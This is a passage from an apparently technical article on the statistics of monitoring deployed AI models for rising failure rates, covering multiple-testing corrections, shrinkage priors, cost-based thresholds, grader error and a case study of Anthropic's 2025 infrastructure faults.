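Most of the other 23 were weaker signals, but five had adjusted p-values of 0.001 or less, with large counts (67 to 187) and ratios of only 1.4 to 1.9. The scan flags any excess that chance is unlikely to explain, while the shrinker's threshold also requires a large ratio.

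The team counted overlapping diagnoses separately, which makes the agreement look stronger than it is. For instance, it counted eye disorders, cataracts and glaucoma as three signals. The comparison also doesn't show which method is more accurate. Each of the shrinker's signals was either a known side effect or plausibly a result of the patients' illnesses, as when people taking diabetes drugs develop eye disease.

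The study also found that the estimates shrank toward a ratio of about 1.5 instead of 1, probably because patients on these drugs were sicker than other members. As a result, the shrinker gave an estimated ratio of 1.4 for mental disorders in patients taking itraconazole, even though none of them had a new diagnosis of a mental disorder. Likewise, if a grader became stricter and all of an AI company's counts rose by half, small streams with no failures would appear to be above normal. Brown and colleagues recommend publishing the details of the prior so that readers can see what the estimates shrink toward.

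### Failures that the prior rules out

Partial pooling can hide a large failure in a small stream. A gamma prior with a shape and rate of 10 implies about a 1 in 140,000 chance that a stream's failure rate has at least tripled. If the rate in the small stream with 4 failures really has risen eightfold, the model will treat most of that increase as random variation.

Learning the prior from the data can make this worse. Suppose the failure rate doubles in ten of the 1,000 streams, and the company fits a single gamma distribution by matching the mean and variance of the counts. The 990 unchanged streams dominate the fit, so its shape parameter is about 103. A stream with 25 failures, enough to trigger an alarm under Bonferroni, then gets an estimated rate of 1.14 times its baseline.

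The problem is the shape of the prior, and a mixture prior can correct it. If the prior is that failure rates have doubled in 1% of streams and are unchanged in the rest, the same 25 failures give a 94% probability that the rate doubled and an estimated rate of 1.94 times the baseline.

A mixture also helps with the small stream. Suppose the company keeps the original prior for 99% of streams and gives the other 1% a much wider gamma distribution, with a mean and standard deviation of 5. The small stream's estimate rises from 1.33 to 2.8, while the larger stream's rises only from 1.50 to 1.51. The small stream now has a 25% chance of belonging to the failing group, which is easily enough to justify reading four replies.

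The health-plan data contain a similar example. Four patients on itraconazole had a joint or bone infection, about 57 times the expected number. The shrinker, which uses a mixture, reduced this ratio only to 19.5, and the pair was its strongest signal. Two patients on terbinafine had a pancreatic disorder, 37 times the expected number, but the shrinker reduced that ratio to 4.2 and gave no signal.

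A heavy-tailed prior allows large effects, but an analysis that uses one won't necessarily find them. Gelman and colleagues describe a survey of about 2,000 people that seemed to show that very attractive parents have more daughters, with girls making up 52% of their births and 44% of everyone else's. With a heavy-tailed prior, the probability of any positive effect was just 58%.

A mixture's weak point is its assumed share of failing streams. If the company assumes 0.1% instead of 1%, the estimate for the small stream falls from 2.8 to 1.5. One day's counts provide little evidence about which share is right. Months of past incidents provide more, though the most extreme failures will have the fewest precedents.

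### Measuring the false alarm rate

A posterior probability describes one stream and depends on the prior. It doesn't limit the number of false alarms across all streams. When Park and colleagues simulated drug reports with no real side effects, the shrinker's false alarm rate depended heavily on the threshold for the 5th percentile of the posterior. A threshold of 1 produced at least one false signal in between 57% and 66% of the datasets, a threshold of 1.5 in about 1% or less, and a threshold of 2 in none.

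The usual threshold of 2 also missed nearly all modest effects, partly by design, since it is meant to exclude ratios below 2. When the true ratios were between 1.2 and 4 and 3% of the side effects were real, the shrinker found 0.5% of the real ones and the scan found 11%. When 10% were real, the shrinker found 3.4% and the scan 7%. The shrinker improved because it estimates its prior from the data, and more real effects made high ratios more plausible under that prior.

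A company can measure the false alarm rate of its own model by simulation. It runs the model on past days when nothing was wrong and counts the alarms at each cut-off, then adds artificial failures to see how many the model catches. In the running example, the company can calculate the false alarm rate directly from the Poisson distribution. If the prior is that the failure rate has doubled in 1% of streams, reaching a 90% posterior probability takes 25 failures. This is the same as the Bonferroni cut-off, so it also produces one false alarm every three weeks. If the company refits the prior each day, the cut-off will move, so the simulation has to repeat the fitting too.

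## How to weigh a missed local failure against a false alarm

In the running example, a strictly corrected test raises an alarm at 25 failures in a stream, while an uncorrected test at the 0.01 level raises one at 19. The choice between them depends mainly on how much worse it is to miss a real failure than to investigate a false alarm. People who disagree about correction often weigh these two errors differently without saying so.

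### The cost rule

Suppose a stream has a high count, and p is the probability that its failure rate has really risen. Let C_false be the cost of investigating a stream where nothing is wrong, and C_miss the net cost of leaving a real failure alone for another day. If the company investigates, it wastes C_false with probability 1 − p. If it doesn't, it loses C_miss with probability p. Investigating is therefore cheaper on average when p × C_miss is greater than (1 − p) × C_false, which is the same as

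p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the company should investigate any alarm with more than a 1 in 51 chance (about 2%) of being real. That includes an alarm that is 97% likely to be false. For a severe category such as self-harm, a monitor can therefore be working properly even when most of its alarms are false.

A ratio of 50 is not extreme. Suppose a false alarm takes up half an hour of an engineer's time. A stream whose failure rate has doubled produces ten extra failures a day, so at this ratio, preventing those ten is worth 25 hours of work, or two and a half hours per bad reply. That seems low for a reply that helps with self-harm and perhaps high for one that fabricates a fact.

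The table turns the rule into counts, assuming that the rate has doubled in one stream out of 1,000.

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Probability cut-off | Failures needed | False alarms a day | Doubled rate caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 25 | 0.05 | 16% |
| 10 | 9% | 22 | 0.7 | 36% |
| 50 | 2% | 19 | 7 | 62% |
| 200 | 0.5% | 17 | 27 | 78% |

The strict correction's cut-off of 25 failures is right here only if a miss is about as bad as a false alarm. The uncorrected test is right if a miss is between 42 and 84 times as bad. If local failures are ten times rarer, the right cut-off is 23 when a miss is 50 times as bad, and the strict cut-off of 25 is right when a miss is about 7 to 13 times as bad. Choosing either rule therefore implies a judgment about how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm, and a disagreement over whether to correct is partly a disagreement over how common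 local failures are.

The rule's weak point is that it treats C_false as fixed. If the company knows that failure rates have doubled in 20 streams that day, a ratio of 50 lowers the cut-off to 15 failures. That produces about 18 true alarms and 82 false ones. The false alarms alone would take 41 hours to review, which no small team can do in a day, so some real failures would go unreviewed.

Hospitals face the same problem with clinical risk models. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, a procedure for auditing these models, compare how hospitals use readmission and sepsis predictions. A false readmission warning takes some of a case manager's time over several days, which a hospital can absorb. A missed case of sepsis can kill within hours, but too many false alerts teach nurses and doctors to ignore the real ones. Roy and colleagues therefore recommend comparing missed sepsis cases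 at a fixed alarm rate.

### One alarm and the whole list

The cost rule uses p, the probability that a single alarm is real, while the false discovery rate (FDR) is an average over a list of alarms. Statisticians call the chance that one particular discovery is false its local false discovery rate, which here is 1 − p. *A frequentist local false discovery rate* (Xiang, Soloff and Fithian, 2025) defines a version that needs no prior, as the share of true null hypotheses among tests with the same result.

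An alarm at the bottom of a list can be much more likely to be false than the average alarm on it. When the failure rate doubles in 20 streams, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure (BH) usually raises alarms at 22 failures or more, and about 9% of those alarms are false. An alarm on a stream with exactly 22 failures has a 20% chance of being false, compared with about 0.1% for a stream with 30. *The edge of discovery* (2022) reruns the simulations from Benjamini and Hochberg's original paper with the false discovery rate limited to 5%. In some settings, the last discovery on the list was worth keeping only for someone willing to accept one false discovery for every two true ones.

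An FDR limit can therefore be too strict or too lenient. If the alarm only prompts someone to read 22 replies, the company should set the threshold well below 22 failures. If the alarm automatically rolls back a model, and a needless rollback does more than four times as much harm as a day's delay, a stream with 22 failures should not trigger a rollback, even though the list as a whole meets its 10% limit.

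### Giving severe categories more of the error budget

A company can build some of its judgement about how much each error matters into strict correction by dividing the 5% limit, α, unequally among its m streams. This method, called *weighted Bonferroni*, gives each stream a weight w and tests it at the level wα/m. *Genome-Wide Significance Levels and Weighted Hypothesis Testing* (2010) traces the method to a 1983 paper by Rosenthal and Rubin. The union bound still holds as long as the weights average one, because the levels then add up to α.

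Suppose 50 of the 1,000 streams cover a severe category and the company gives them half of the 5%. Each of those 50 is then tested at 0.025/50 = 0.0005, ten times the level under an equal split, and each of the other 950 is tested at about 0.000026.

| Streams | Equal budget: failures needed | Doubled rate caught | Unequal budget: failures needed | Doubled rate caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 severe | 25 | 16% | 23 | 28% |
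| 950 others | 25 | 16% | 26 | 11% |

For a tripled rate, power rises from 84% to 92% in the severe streams and falls to 79% in the others.

This trade helps less than it appears to, because the other streams outnumber those in the severe category 19 to 1. If every stream is equally likely to fail, the average chance of catching a doubled failure rate drops from 16% to 12%. The company gains only if a miss in the severe category is at least seven times as harmful as a miss elsewhere. That is easy to believe of self-harm compared with fabricated facts, but much harder to believe if the company declares half its categories severe.

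Genovese, Roeder and Wasserman (2006), in *False discovery control with p-value weighting*, apply the same idea to BH. The company fixes weights that average one, divides each p-value by its weight, and runs BH on the results. In the earlier proof for BH, an unaffected stream with weight w now adds at most wq/m to the FDR instead of q/m. The weights add up to m, so the total is still at most q. This bound holds if the tests are independent and the company chooses the weights before anyone sees the p-values. Later work extended it to the positive dependence that ordinary BH allows, as *False discovery rate control with compound p-values* (2025) notes.

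With the same weights and a 10% limit, weighted BH flags a severe stream that fails alone at 22 failures instead of 25, which raises its chance of detection from 17% to about 36%. Any other stream that fails alone still needs 25 failures, so it loses no power, because 24 just missed the unweighted threshold and 25 still just meets the weighted one. The other streams lose some power when many streams fail at once.

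Genovese and colleagues designed their weights to favour hypotheses that are more likely to show a real effect. In their simulations, good guesses about which ones those were raised power substantially, while bad guesses reduced it only slightly, even when every guess was wrong. These results are less reassuring for weights based on severity, because a severe category is not more likely to fail than a mild one, so the weights shift power between categories without increasing the total.

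The company can also build severity into the error rate. In 1997, Benjamini and Hochberg proposed counting some false discoveries more heavily than others. *Weighted False Discovery Rate Control in Large-Scale Multiple Testing* (Basu, Cai and colleagues, 2015) gives each test two weights, one for the harm of a false discovery and one for the value of a true one. This suits monitoring, where a false alarm about self-harm takes no longer to check than one about harassment, but a true alarm about self-harm is worth far more. The company would keep the weights for false alarms equal and vary only the weights for true ones.

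A team could abuse any of these weights by raising the weight of a stream it already suspects or lowering the weight of one that embarrasses it. Basu and colleagues recommend setting weights before seeing the data, explaining them in the analysis plan, avoiding extreme values, and checking how much the results change with different weights.

### A quota of false alarms

Engineers may find it easier to say how many false alarms they can handle than to quantify the harm from a miss. Suppose a team can spend about 12 hours a week on false alarms, which is enough for 25 of them. The 1,000 streams can then together produce 25/7 = 3.6 false alarms a day, or 0.0036 each. That gives a cut-off of 20 failures a day. A stream whose failure rate has doubled reaches this cut-off on 53% of days, compared with 16% for the cut-off under strict correction. This approach amounts to a limit on the per-family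 error rate (PFER), the expected number of false discoveries.

The quota can also favour severe categories. If the 50 severe streams get 10 of the 25 weekly false alarms, their cut-off falls to 17 failures, and monitoring detects a doubled failure rate on 78% of days. The other 950 streams share the remaining 15 false alarms, so their cut-off is 21 failures and the detection rate is 44%.

Unlike BH, a quota keeps the cut-off for Korean unchanged when Spanish breaks. It is also less sensitive than strict correction to the choice of error level, since nobody has to justify 5%. But it doesn't control the share of alarms that are real. If one stream doubles for a single day every ten days, 98% or 99% of the alarms under this quota are false. The company can check them all, but its engineers will need to remember why they are checking alarms that are mostly false.

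Basu and colleagues describe the best rule for a fixed expected number of false discoveries. It ranks the tests by

(cost of a false alarm × (1 − p)) / (value of a true alarm × p)

and takes those with the lowest scores until it uses up the quota. The cost rule produces the same ranking but stops where the score reaches 1. The two therefore differ only in where they stop, and comparing them can show that a team is too small. With one doubled stream in 1,000, a quota of 25 a week fits a company that thinks a miss costs between 21 and 42 times as much as a false alarm. If its managers believe the ratio is 200, they should be paying for about 95 hours a week of false alarms.

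### Segments too small to test

No way of weighing missed failures against false alarms can make up for too little data. If a segment has only 2,000 turns a day and a category normally fails 5 times per 100,000 turns, the company expects 3 failures in 30 days. Under strict correction across 1,000 streams, the 30-day count has to reach 13 to raise an alarm. If the failure rate triples, the expected count is still only 9, and the count reaches 13 about 12% of the time, compared with less than 1% if the rate doubles.

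Relaxing the correction helps more in these small streams than in the large ones, and it adds much less work. If one stream in 1,000 has a tripled failure rate and the cost ratio is 50, the cost rule sets the alarm threshold at 9 failures, which catches a tripled rate 54% of the time. If all 1,000 streams were this small, they would produce about four false alarms a month, because each stream is tested once in 30 days instead of 30 times. Checking each alarm means reading about nine replies.

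To do better than 54%, the company needs more information, and there are three places to get it.

A monitoring team can count failures over a longer window. Over 90 days, it would expect 9 failures at the normal rate, and the strict cut-off for an alarm is 24. If the rate triples for the whole window, the count has a 74% chance of reaching the cut-off, but by the end users will have had about 18 more failures than at the normal rate. A long window also dilutes short-lived increases. If the rate triples for only 30 of the 90 days, the expected count is 15 and the chance of an alarm is 2%, compared with 12% for a 30-day window that covers the increase.

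The company can grade more turns. If the 2,000 daily turns are a 10% sample, like the one in the coding-agent study *Wink*, grading the whole segment gives 10 expected failures in ten days. The strict rule then detects a tripled rate 84% of the time, and 20 days sooner. This is the best remedy when the traffic exists, because the company can pay for extra grading only in the segments that need it. If the segment has only 2,000 turns a day, the company could have the model write new replies to old conversations, as OpenAI did for its forecasts, but this could miss a fault in the live product.

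The last remedy is to pool the segment with similar ones, which works best for a failure they share. If failures triple in all ten small segments, the total rises from 30 to 90, which is easy to detect. If they triple in only one, the total rises to 36, only about one standard deviation above normal. Partial pooling with the gamma prior used earlier would estimate that segment's rate at only 1.46 times normal after 9 failures where 3 were expected.

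Simply adding up failures also raises an ethical problem, because it puts a company's smallest groups of users last. A tripled rate in this segment means six extra failures a month, while a doubled rate in an ordinary stream of the running example means ten extra a day. If the company thinks those users are owed the same protection as everyone else, it has to give each of their failures more weight.

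### Reporting what a test could have found

On most dashboards, a small stream without alarms looks the same as a healthy one. Roy and colleagues built KAISEN partly to tell them apart. It flags groups below a minimum size instead of testing them, and for every attribute it reports the smallest gap between groups it could reliably detect.

They tried it on simulated patients with 16 diseases, dividing them by 15 attributes such as age, income and insurance. The gap they measured is the larger of the differences in true positive rates and false positive rates between two groups. For 80% power, the smallest detectable gap is roughly

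2.8 × √(2p(1 − p)/n),

where n is the number of patients with the disease in the smallest group and p is a reference rate, which they set at 0.30. The largest gap between age groups averaged 0.11 and was significant for none of the 16 diseases. But the smallest age group had only about 30 patients with the disease, so the detectable gap was 0.33. As Roy and colleagues put it, the audit "cannot distinguish absence of disparity from absence of resolution."

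Group size also affected which gaps looked important. The gap by food security was significant for all 16 diseases, even though it was smaller (0.19) than the gap by race (0.27), which was significant for 11. The smallest racial group had about nine patients with the disease, while the smallest food-security group had 123. The largest gap, 0.70, was between combinations of race and insurance. Roy and colleagues did not test it because some combinations had as few as 30 patients and the team had not set a minimum size for these groups in advance.

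The formula is only a rough guide, even on this simulated data. For 12 of the 15 attributes, the measured gap was smaller than the formula's detectable gap, yet seven of those 12 were significant for every disease. The formula evidently overstated how large a gap had to be to reach significance.

A company that counts failures can calculate its own limits from the Poisson distribution. The table gives the smallest rise that strict correction over 1,000 streams would catch 80% of the time. The last column shows how long it would take to collect that much data from the small segment.

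| Expected failures | Failures needed | Smallest rise caught 80% of the time | Days at 2,000 turns a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 10 times | 10 |
| 3 | 13 | 5.3 times | 30 |
| 10 | 25 | 2.9 times | 100 |
| 30 | 55 | 2.0 times | 300 |

Reliably detecting a doubled rate in this segment would take ten months. The dashboard message "no alarm; a fivefold rise would probably have shown" is far more informative for the segment's product manager than a green light. It also shows where more grading would be worth the money.

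### The Claude incident of 2025

In August and early September 2025, three faults caused Anthropic's model Claude to give some users worse replies. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes in unusual detail how a localized failure can escape notice. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip and offers it through its own service, Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI.

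The longest-running fault was a routing error. From 5 August, it sent some requests to the model Sonnet 4, about 0.8% at first, to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread its traffic sent more requests to the wrong servers, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. The share varied by platform, peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Bedrock and staying below 0.0004% on Vertex AI.

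The harm was also concentrated in certain users, because a user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to have later requests sent there too. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period had at least one message misrouted.

The other two faults began in late August. A wrong setting on servers with Google's chips occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies, or obvious syntax errors into code. A change to how Claude picks its next word triggered a hidden bug in a compiler, the software that translates programs for the chip, and the bug sometimes dropped the most likely word. Anthropic confirmed this bug in Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in two other models. Neither fault affected Bedrock or Vertex AI.

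Users began complaining in early August, but at first Anthropic could not distinguish their complaints from the usual variation in feedback. It began to investigate late in the month. Its evaluations did not show the decline, in part because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. The three faults also produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so the reports did not point to one cause. When complaints jumped on 29 August, Anthropic did not immediately connect the increase with that day's traffic change.

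In the running example, Anthropic did not publish failure rates, so suppose misrouted replies failed ten times as often as others. With 0.8% of traffic affected, the overall failure rate would rise by 7%. A stream that normally averages 10 failures a day would average 10.7, and a category total would go from 500 to 536, which is well within chance variation. Splitting the traffic by language and product would not have helped detect the fault, because it had nothing to do with either.

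Splitting the data by server type would have exposed the problem at once. In a million turns a day, 8,000 would go to the wrong servers. Among those, a category that normally has 4 failures would have 40, and even the strict rule needs only 15 to raise an alarm. The company would have to test the total for each server type rather than also split every existing stream by server, which would leave each stream with only 160 misrouted turns a day and less than one failure among them.

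Platform totals would also have pointed to Anthropic's own service as the main source of trouble. They would have been less help in finding the cause of the compiler bug. Its appearance depended on factors such as which operations ran just before and whether debugging tools were on, and the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. No way of splitting the data would have helped if the graders missed the damage, as Anthropic's evaluations did.

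Statistics may be the wrong tool for catching some of these failures. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a commenter, Mike Hearn, who was struck by the apparent lack of unit tests, which check software against a known right answer. Unit tests need no baseline, and neither does a check for unexpected characters, which Anthropic has added to its deployment process. Anthropic also promised more sensitive evaluations, which it said it would run continuously on its live systems.

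A similar incident followed in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes it to three separate changes that affected different traffic at different times and together looked like a general decline. Splitting the data by product would have helped, because the changes affected Claude Code and two related products but not the service for outside developers. However, one fault occurred only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, an attribute few companies would think to monitor. Another fault, a single instruction to keep answers short, passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic found the harm only when it ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop.

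## Whether the individual tests can be trusted

Every correction method starts with p-values and sets a threshold for significance. The guarantees of these methods assume that a stream with nothing wrong produces a p-value of 0.01 or less on at most 1% of days, and 0.00005 or less on at most one day in 20,000. This is true by design in the running example, because each stream has a known, constant failure rate and Poisson counts. Real traffic is less regular, and no correction method can fix p-values that are too small to begin with.

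### Extra variation

The variance of a Poisson count equals its mean. Suppose a stream still averages 10 failures a day, but its underlying rate moves up or down by about a third from day to day because different people use the product for different things. The variance of the count is then 20 instead of 10. If the rate follows a gamma distribution, the counts follow a negative binomial distribution, and the chance of 25 or more failures in a day is 0.45%, compared with 0.005% under the Poisson distribution.

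The 1,000 streams therefore produce about 4.5 false alarms a day under the strict rule, instead of one every three weeks.

| Failures needed | False alarms a day, variance 10 | False alarms a day, variance 20 | Doubled rate caught, with extra variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 7 | 44 | 54% |
| 25 | 0.05 | 4.5 | 26% |
| 36 | practically none | 0.03 | 4% |

The damage grows with the strictness of the cut-off. At 19 failures there are six times as many false alarms as the company expects, and at 25 nearly a hundred times as many. To get back to its 5% limit, the company has to require 36 failures. It then catches a doubled rate on 4% of days, compared with 16% if the counts were really Poisson, and a tripled rate on 28%, compared with 84%. (These figures assume that the daily swings grow in proportion to the rate.)

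Day-to-day swings in the failure rate affect tests on totals even more than tests on single streams. If a whole category's rate swings by 5% from day to day, the change is too small to see in a stream that averages 10 failures, but it raises the standard deviation of the category's total of 500 from 22 to 34. With a Bonferroni cut-off of about 590, the 20 category totals should together produce a false alarm about once every three years. With the 5% swing, they produce one roughly every ten days. The totals are still worth testing alongside the streams, but they need their own estimate of how much they vary.

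Evidence from production suggests that such swings matter. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates the daily share of views that go to content violating a given policy. In many policy areas, label quality and shifts in topic explained more of the day-to-day variation than sampling error did. Grading more content won't remove variation from those two sources.

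Averaging over a week helps less than it seems to if one day resembles the next. If ρ₁ is the correlation between consecutive days, ρ₂ between days two apart and so on, the variance of a seven-day average is larger than it would be for independent days by a factor of

1 + 2 Σ (1 − ℓ/7) ρ_ℓ, summed over ℓ from 1 to 6.

If the correlation between consecutive days is 0.5 and halves with each further day, the factor is about 2.4. Dobi and colleagues therefore treat the textbook formula for the smallest detectable change as a best case and check it against the series' past behavior.

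### When "no change" is the wrong null hypothesis

Williams and colleagues compared how much weekly failure rates varied while one model was in use with how much they changed when OpenAI replaced it. The median variation within a deployment was larger than the median change between adjacent deployments. Above the 75th percentile, the changes between deployments were larger, so the biggest changes tended to come with a new model.

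This finding is hard to interpret because OpenAI also updated the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with every conversation, while each model was in use. Some of the variation must also be chance. The 200,000 conversations from GPT-5 cover about 14 weeks, so if they were evenly spread, an average week had only four or five cases of harassment. The comparison also leaves out GPT-5.4, which had only two weeks of data. Still, it gives a company little reason to believe that its rates stay constant between releases.

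If failure rates drift slightly over time, a test of "no change" will keep flagging drifts that nobody wants to act on. Over a month, a category in the running example has about 15,000 failures with a standard deviation of 122, so a drift of only 5%, or 750 failures, is about six standard deviations. Dolin and colleagues' tolerance is meant to solve this problem.

With a tolerance, the company might test whether a stream's rate exceeds 1.5 times its baseline, and calculate the p-value as though the rate were exactly at that limit, where a false alarm is most likely. In the running example, the limit is 15 failures a day and the strict cut-off rises to 33. With the extra variation described above, the 1,000 streams now raise about one alarm a week instead of 4.5 a day. Some of those alarms are correct, since a stream's true rate is above 1.5 times its average on about 7% of days.

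This makes the test less powerful on a single day's data. If the counts are otherwise Poisson, the daily count reaches 33 failures on 0.5% of days when the rate has doubled and on 32% when it has tripled. The same test is much more useful over a week, when the baseline is 70 failures and the cut-off is 148. The weekly count is almost certain to reach the cut-off if the rate has tripled, but does so only about a quarter of the time if it has doubled. That seems acceptable for a mild category. For self-harm, a company may not want to tolerate even a 50% rise, and it will then have to accept more alarms.

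A tolerance reduces sensitivity less for totals, where small drifts do the most harm. With a 10% tolerance, a category total raises an alarm at about 645 failures, which a 5% daily swing would almost never produce.

### Small groups and skewed scores

Some graders give each reply a severity score instead of a yes or no. These scores are often skewed, with many low values and a few very high ones, and an ordinary t-test can then give inaccurate p-values in small groups. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses a method that makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution.

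The method gives each of the n observations in a group a weight wᵢ. Equal weights of 1/n reproduce the group's actual average. If that average is above the tolerance, the method looks for the weights, as close to equal as possible, that would bring the average down to the tolerance. The statistic

T = −2 Σ ln(n wᵢ)

measures how far the weights had to move. If the average is already within the tolerance, T is zero. In large samples, a group exactly at the tolerance gets T = 0 half the time and otherwise a value from the chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. The p-value is therefore half the chance that such a variable exceeds T, so a T of 2.71 gives a p-value of 0.05.

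*Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) tested this on many small groups at once. The researchers simulated 1,000 observations in 26 groups, about 38 in each, with a tolerance of 0.25, and applied the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure (BH) with a 5% limit. They also tried a screening version of the method, meant for early warning, that accepts more false flags. In the table, the false flagging columns show how often at least one group was flagged when all 26 were exactly at the tolerance. The power columns show the share of groups flagged when all 26 exceeded it, by 0.25 for the normal data and by 0.10 for the skewed data.

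| Method | False flagging, normal | False flagging, skewed | Power, normal | Power, skewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical likelihood | 5% | 5% | 29% | 60% |
| t-test | 3% | 0% | 25% | 28% |
| Screening version | 90% | 85% | 59% | 69% |

On skewed data, the t-test never raised a false flag but missed most of the groups that empirical likelihood found. The screening version appears to perform very badly when no group is above the tolerance. It does better when some are. With half the groups above the tolerance in the normal data, it caught 58% of them, compared with 19%, though on average 16% of its flags were false, compared with 4%. Tang and colleagues do not claim that BH controls the error rate of the screening version's scores.

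Each simulation ran only 100 times, so a measured 5% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 11%. Both papers also assume that observations are independent. The method protects against an unusual distribution of scores within a group, but not against a problem on a particular day that raises all the scores together.

The exact count test is better than empirical likelihood for rare yes-or-no failures. For such data, empirical likelihood amounts to an ordinary likelihood ratio, and its large-sample approximation is inaccurate when there are few failures. For 4 failures where 0.5 were expected, the approximation gives a p-value of about 0.00095, roughly half the exact value of 0.0018.

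### One cause, hundreds of alarms

Extra variation is a problem even when each stream varies independently, and it is worse when many streams move together, as they often do. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that drift can come from the model, its retrieval system, its tools or its refusal policy, as well as from users' prompts. Any of these can affect every language and product on the same day.

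Suppose the company updates its graders, and the new ones flag 50% more replies even though the model's behavior hasn't changed. Every stream's average rises from 10 failures to 15 overnight. The strict rule raises about 11 alarms that day. BH raises about 340, because each alarm loosens the cut-off for the rest until 17 failures are enough to trigger one.

News events are harder to handle because they can raise a failure rate even when the model hasn't changed. In the week of an election, more people ask for abusive jokes about politicians, so the failure rate for harassment may really rise. The same is true when students come back in September. The alarms correctly detect the increase, but an engineer would naturally look for the cause in the model rather than in what users are asking for.

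The company can correct for a change that affects every stream by comparing each stream with the day's overall failure level. After the grader update, total failures rise from 10,000 to 15,000, so the company would expect 15 failures in each stream and require 33 before flagging it. The company then needs a separate alarm on the total, because this adjustment would also hide a model that had got worse everywhere.

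### Graders that mislabel

For a rare failure, most of what a monitor counts may be grader error. If θ is the true failure rate, r the share of real failures that the grader catches, and f the share of harmless replies that it wrongly flags, then

measured rate = rθ + f(1 − θ).

Dobi and colleagues calculate that when the true failure rate is 0.1%, a false positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of all positive labels wrong. Missed failures affect the measured failure rate less, because they only reduce the count of real failures by the share missed.

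Self-harm is much rarer than that. At GPT-5.4's rate of 3.7 per 100,000, a stream of 20,000 turns a day has about 0.7 real failures. A grader that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000 would flag about 20.7 replies a day, 20 of them wrongly. If the real failure rate doubles, the daily count rises to 21.3. Even a tenfold increase raises it only to 26.7, which is so far below the strict cut-off of 42 that the monitor misses the increase on more than 99% of days. But if the grader starts wrongly flagging one harmless reply in 500, the count roughly doubles with no change in the real failure rate.

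Changing the grader can easily change a measured failure rate. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) swapped one language-model judge for another, and the share of responses labelled unsafe rose from 6.4% to 17.4% on the same responses. The estimated differences between prompt versions hardly changed. At least in that study, comparisons made with one grader seem much more reliable than the absolute rates.

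Graders also do worse in some languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint exercise by government AI institutes in which people checked a model's safety labels in ten languages. The model and the human annotators disagreed on 18.9% of labels in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin, and on more than 5% in six of the ten languages. These figures can't be read as false positive rates, because the most common disagreement was a miss, where a response opened with a warning and then gave harmful help, and because many of the prompts were designed to provoke harm. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) similarly found that judges and people usually agreed more than 85% of the time, but notably less in Igbo.

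A constant difference between languages in how often the grader wrongly flags replies does little harm if each stream has its own baseline, which absorbs the difference, but it causes false alarms if streams share a baseline. Suppose a grader wrongly flags one reply in 2,000 in most languages and one in 1,000 in Japanese, and real failures are too rare to matter. Most streams average 10 false labels a day, and the 100 Japanese streams average 20 each. With a shared baseline of 10, the Japanese streams alone produce about 16 alarms a day under the strict rule.

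### Repairing the baseline

The running example treats the baseline as known, but in practice the company has to estimate it. If it uses one past week and treats the result as exact, false alarms under the strict rule roughly triple, to about one a week, because some streams will have had unusually few failures that week by chance. The company can allow for this by comparing today's count directly with the past week's. If nothing has changed, each failure in those eight days has a one in eight chance of falling on today, so today's count follows a binomial distribution given the total. After a week with 70 failures, the cut-off is 27 instead of 25.

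A longer window gives a steadier baseline but may be out of date. A short window that moves forward every day has a worse fault, because an ongoing failure becomes part of the baseline. After a week at double the normal rate, the baseline has doubled too, and the failure no longer stands out. It would be safer for the company to leave a gap between the baseline and the day it tests, and to exclude days with known incidents. Past windows also show how much the counts vary. This is hard to estimate from one stream's history, but the ratio of variance to mean over 1,000 streams and several weeks is a good estimate. A ratio near 2 would have revealed the problem at the start of this section.

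### Controls and human checks

To find out why many streams moved at once, the company can keep two control sets. One is an archive of old replies, which it regrades every day. The other is a fixed set of prompts, to which the current model writes new replies.

| What changed | Archived replies, graded again | Fixed prompts, answered afresh | Live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grader | moves | moves | moves |
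| The model | steady | moves | moves |
| The users | steady | steady | moves |

*LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026) uses an archive of papers from 2020 to 2022 to measure how often a detector of machine-written papers wrongly flags a paper. It counts every detection in the archive as false, on the assumption that language models like ChatGPT did not exist then. A monitoring company has no archive that is free of failures, but it can notice that the labels have changed without one. Fixed prompts are less reliable, because they can miss a fault that occurs only in the live product or on new kinds of questions.

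Human reviewers can measure the grader's errors, and the company can then solve the equation above for the true rate:

θ = (measured rate − f) / (r − f).

This correction works badly for rare failures. If reviewers check 10,000 harmless replies and find 10 wrongly flagged, the estimate of f has a standard error of about 32 per 100,000, nearly nine times the real rate of self-harm. In small segments, the correction can also produce negative rates. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) had only three human labels of one kind for a film dataset, and three of its four corrected rates for that dataset were below zero. Adding machine labels can't make up for a small audit. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) found that with 600 human-checked job postings, having the model label more postings eventually stopped reducing the uncertainty.

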